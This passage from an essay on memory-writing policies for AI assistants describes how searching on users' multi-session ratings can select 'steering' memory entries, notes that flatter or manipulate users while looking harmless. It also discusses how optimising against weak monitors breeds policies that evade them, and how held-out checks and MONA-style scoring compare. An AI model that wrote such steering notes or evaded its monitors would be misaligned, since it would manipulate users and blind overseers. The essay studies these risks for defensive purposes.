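A noisier test weakens this effect. Suppose one finalist is Steer, the other four are like Facts, and every session is an independent pass or fail. With 100 sessions per finalist, Steer wins about 44% of the time, compared with 20% if the developer chose at random. With 2,000 sessions each, it wins about 99% of the time.

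More careful statistics don't help either. Sui and colleagues choose their final program by its average score minus a margin that shrinks as the program is evaluated more times. This guards against choosing a program that scored well by chance, but Steer's lead isn't due to chance, and further evaluations would confirm it.

A pass mark is safer than a ranking. If the developer sets the mark at 0.62 and gives the chosen policy 1,000 sessions, the None policy passes about 10% of the time, Facts about 98%, and Steer almost always. The test then usually rejects memory that doesn't work and gives Steer little advantage over Facts. A mark of 0.67 would reject Facts and accept Steer, so the developer has to set the mark beforehand and not raise it to look for a better policy. Testing candidates until one scores very high would amount to ranking them.

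A developer can also use the test to help find steering, by comparing its result with the overseer's forecast. In the running example, the overseer forecasts a gain of 0.08 from accurate facts. Facts improves session 2 by 0.10 over None, close to that forecast. Steer improves it by 0.20, but the forecast is still 0.08 if the overseer gave no credit to Steer's rating notes. That gap of 0.12 is a good reason to read Steer's entries closely, although an excellent note that the overseer underrated would also produce a gap.

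A check based on this gap works better if it only rejects finalists and its results don't guide the search. Suppose 5% of finalists steer, and the check catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. If the developer picks at random from the finalists that pass, the chance of getting a steering policy falls from 5% to about 1%. If the results guided the search, it would favour steering policies that pass, and the check would catch fewer than 80% of them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

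Two forum posts discuss the same choice, between training on a measure and holding it in reserve, for AI training in general. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned AI 90% of the time, but who also has a fairly good test of alignment. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that some measures are better used in training and others better held in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can still measure alignment. A multi-session test with live users belongs in reserve because it is the only measure here that shows what a policy does to people over time.

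### Whether the cost is worth paying

People who favour multi-session scores can argue that memory exists to help later sessions, so a score that ignores those sessions is only a guess at how useful the memory will be. Results from hand-designed memory systems support this argument. Extracting facts and linking them in a graph look like sensible ways to keep notes, and many overseers would have approved the results. Only tests on later questions showed how often these methods lowered accuracy.

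The same applies to rewriting and deleting. Bao and colleagues examined Mem0, which lets a language model update or delete old entries. On LoCoMo, fewer than 2% of its decisions changed or removed stored text. When they switched off updating and deleting, accuracy rose from 67.36% to 69.42%. An overseer reading one of those updates might well have thought it an improvement.

This is a strong argument for measuring outcomes, but not for measuring them with live ratings. Bao and colleagues used recorded conversations and questions with known answers, so no memory system could score higher by changing the user. The combined protocol still uses outcomes of that kind in its search for reading, and excludes only those that a policy could have influenced through its own earlier sessions.

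A second argument for multi-session scores is that current searches are too weak to find steering. In a search as small as MAPE's, chance can easily outweigh a lead like Steer's. A developer who rejects useful notes for fear of steering definitely loses their benefit, to avoid a harm that nobody has yet seen such a search produce.

The opposing side replies that this protection disappears as searches improve. More candidates, more sessions and better proposing models help a search find steering as well as useful memory. Developers can't count on noticing the steering afterwards, because the memory entry that causes it may look as harmless as the lucky red armband in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A company whose new policy has just raised its ratings also has little reason to look for a problem.

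Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify losing performance. They advised monitoring more closely first and correcting the reward when a hack appeared. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also expected this trade-off to change as systems became more capable and developers could no longer assume that ratings were independent of the system's own actions.

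That advice is almost two years old, and memory makes one of its assumptions less plausible even in a weak system, because ratings then depend on what the assistant did in earlier sessions. The other assumption, that the stakes are low, is still reasonable for hotel bookings but much less so for an assistant that remembers someone's debts or symptoms.

Developers who accept the loss in capability still have no guarantee against steering, because it can have causes other than the incentive they removed. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a particular character, it may pursue reward hacks that its later training never encouraged. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection to short-sighted training, that a model could learn to optimise for goals of its own accord while it runs. For memory, the more ordinary risk is that a language model learned to please people before the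 search began, and so may write "responds well to praise" under any of the scoring designs.

So someone has to read the memory entries, whichever score the developer uses. Xiong and colleagues likewise call for systematic inspection of searched memory designs, by people and possibly by AI, as such systems grow. Inspection is more likely to work if the search hasn't selected for notes that raise ratings and look harmless.

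The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew more about how much capability is lost by scoring memory policies on approval. A developer could make a first estimate without live users by searching for memory-writing policies on LoCoMo twice, scoring them once by the overseer's approval and once by the accuracy of later answers. Both searches would use the same reader and the same number of candidates. The difference in accuracy on conversations not used in the searches would show how much useful memory the overseer had failed to recognise.
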